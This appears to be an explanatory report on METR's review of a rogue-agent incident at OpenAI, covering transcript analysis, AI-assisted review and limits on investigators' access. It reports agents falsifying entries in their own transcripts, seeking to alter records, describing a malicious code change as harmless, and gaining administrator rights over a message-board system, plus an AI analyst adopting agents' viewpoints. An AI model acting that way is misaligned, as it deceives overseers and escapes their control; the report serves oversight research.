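METR looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example by running a command that prints the date. It then estimated the times of the steps in between by spacing them evenly. If a transcript shows 14:00 at step 100 and 14:10 at step 120, each step gets half a minute, which puts step 105 at 14:02:30. But if step 103 was a download that took eight minutes, the estimate for step 105 would be several minutes too early.

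The team checked the method by hiding one known time, estimating it from the others and measuring the error. Over about 139,000 such tests, the median error was about 12 seconds, 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was off by about nine hours. The test somewhat overstates the method's accuracy because known times tend to occur close together, so it favours the parts of a transcript where times are easy to estimate.

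OpenAI also retrieved the exact times of 20 actions. Known times in the transcripts were accurate to within a few seconds, and estimated ones to within a few minutes. This smaller test is valuable because the exact times came from outside the transcripts. None of this work would have been necessary if the recorder had saved a time with every event.

### Using AI to read the transcripts

Many of the transcripts contained millions of tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute would need around 100 hours for a two-million-token transcript, at about three-quarters of a word per token. The team therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model.

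The model searched all the transcripts twelve times, each time for a different kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or trying to alert them. It listed relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other copies of the model read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, and wrote up their findings. The team then checked selected passages by hand, but the AI analysis ran to well over a thousand pages, and METR had to accept much of it without checking.

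The team found several errors in the AI analysts' work. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One agent had given a malicious code change a harmless-looking description, and the analyst's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the team asked another analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first account might have been too harsh.

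The wording of the question also affected the numbers. One search found that at least 20% of the agents were clearly interested in altering their own transcripts. Earlier searches, which used looser criteria and also counted some other forms of tampering, gave a figure of around 50%. Reviewers who report such percentages should also publish the instructions they gave the model.

GPT-5.6 Sol also had a kind of conflict of interest, because about 5% of the agents in the incident were copies of it. METR noticed no lies in GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis but isn't confident it would have caught them. A model from another company would be a sensible second reader. People should also read a random sample of passages, since they can't find what the model overlooked by reading only what it selects.

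METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. However, people couldn't have done a similar investigation in six days, so the practical alternative was to examine far fewer transcripts.

### When agents can change their own records

Agents had falsified some entries in about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases the team found were small and obvious, but METR can't rule out subtler ones. An earlier search for deception had missed the falsified entries, and the team learned of them only on its third visit.

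A hash chain would not have solved this problem, because it shows whether an entry was changed later, not whether the entry was true. The recorder has to be somewhere the agent can't reach, such as a proxy on a separate machine. In October 2026, METR argued more generally that tools for observing AI systems should count as security-critical infrastructure.

Reviewers also need a second source to check the record against. Without the message board at OpenAI, the team couldn't have shown that most of the relevant transcripts were missing. But the board wasn't fully secure either. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied it, agents had gained administrator rights over a system that ran it. METR found no successful deletions and thinks significant changes are unlikely, though it had no transcripts from the last days before the copy.

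A record kept by another organisation, such as the payment company's list of the shop's refunds, is safer to rely on. Hugging Face reported that it cut off the agents' access on 13 July, which matched the transcripts.

### What the team couldn't run or publish

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model, and told METR that even OpenAI's own researchers couldn't use it. The team therefore couldn't continue any of those sessions from a chosen step to see what the model would have done if, for example, its task had been possible. The team could still run GPT-5.6 Sol, but a different model is a poor substitute for this kind of experiment.

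Locking the model away may have been a reasonable precaution, but it also removed the best way to test explanations for the agents' behaviour. A company could address both concerns by keeping the model in an isolated system and letting investigators run it there under supervision.

OpenAI also allowed only thirty extracts from the agents' raw chains of thought in the public version of the team's report, citing intellectual property. The private version contained more than 100. METR paraphrased others, putting the paraphrases in curly brackets and marking words whose meaning it was unsure of. It omitted one ambiguous passage because a paraphrase would have seemed more certain than the original.

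The report marks its paraphrases, which is good practice, but readers can't check them. Much of its account of why agents joined the attack depends on short, fragmentary notes that even the team found hard to interpret. With the full transcripts, a second reviewer could test those interpretations. The thirty extracts were chosen for their importance, so they can't show what was typical.

### The dispute over independence

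Some readers of the report praised the team's work but objected to calling it independent, partly because OpenAI had decided what the team could investigate. The company set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI has said that agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and that they continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July. METR acknowledges that both were outside the scope. So were the causes of the behaviour, any wider pattern of similar incidents, and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation.

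Critics also thought three people and six days were far too little for an incident of this size. They disliked OpenAI's power to redact the report and pointed out that the company could choose not to invite the same reviewers again. A reader commenting on the online summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report* made a similar point: "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

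METR admits that it knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this pressure affected its decisions during drafting and redaction. It still stands by its substantive conclusions. It credits OpenAI with inviting the team back twice, answering questions openly and sharing over a thousand unredacted transcripts, and calls the exercise "an excellent precedent".

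The three visits give both sides some support. After the first, the team reported that it couldn't draw confident conclusions. On 3 August it proposed a broader set of data but offered to continue without it, as long as the report explained the limitations. OpenAI initially accepted that offer because assembling the data would take too long. The company supplied the nearly complete set only after the second visit, when the tests showed how little the transcripts covered. An investigation limited to the planned two days would have missed most of the evidence, including the falsified entries. Further visits corrected this, but only because OpenAI chose to allow them.

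The investigation seems a reliable guide to what the agents did on the board between 8 and 13 July. It can't establish why they did it or how often similar things happened elsewhere. Those questions were out of scope, so more staff or longer visits would not have answered them.

Some critics want investigators to have legal powers. Two experts, Arnold and Llerena, write in Common Dreams that, as far as they know, everyone who has examined the Hugging Face incident did so with OpenAI's consent. They call for a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and work with outside experts such as METR. According to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, US Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions, due by 1 October, and asked for records of its policies and of how it had dealt with rogue AI activity. Such demands can reach material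 that a company would prefer to exclude from a review, but a government body would still need people who can interpret millions of tokens of agent reasoning.

### The access METR asks for

METR published its own proposal for such investigations on 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to keep systematic records of incidents and have independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the most serious ones. A narrower investigation would first establish basic facts, and a full one might take weeks or months. At OpenAI, METR lacked much of the access that the proposal lists.

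| Access requested in the proposal | What the team had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Search the training data with AI classifiers for similar incidents | Outside the scope |
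| Retrain a model without parts of its data to see whether the behaviour changes (for the most thorough investigations) | Outside the scope |

Searching the training data could reveal whether earlier versions of the model had behaved the same way and been rewarded for it. Retraining could give stronger evidence of a cause, but it would be expensive, and few companies are likely to offer it.

In its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR also asked for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to assessors and to the public. Without them, each review team has to negotiate its own access and depend on the company's goodwill. Standards would also have to cover what companies keep, because a right to see complete transcripts or run the original model is of little use if the company didn't save the time of each action or has already deleted the model.
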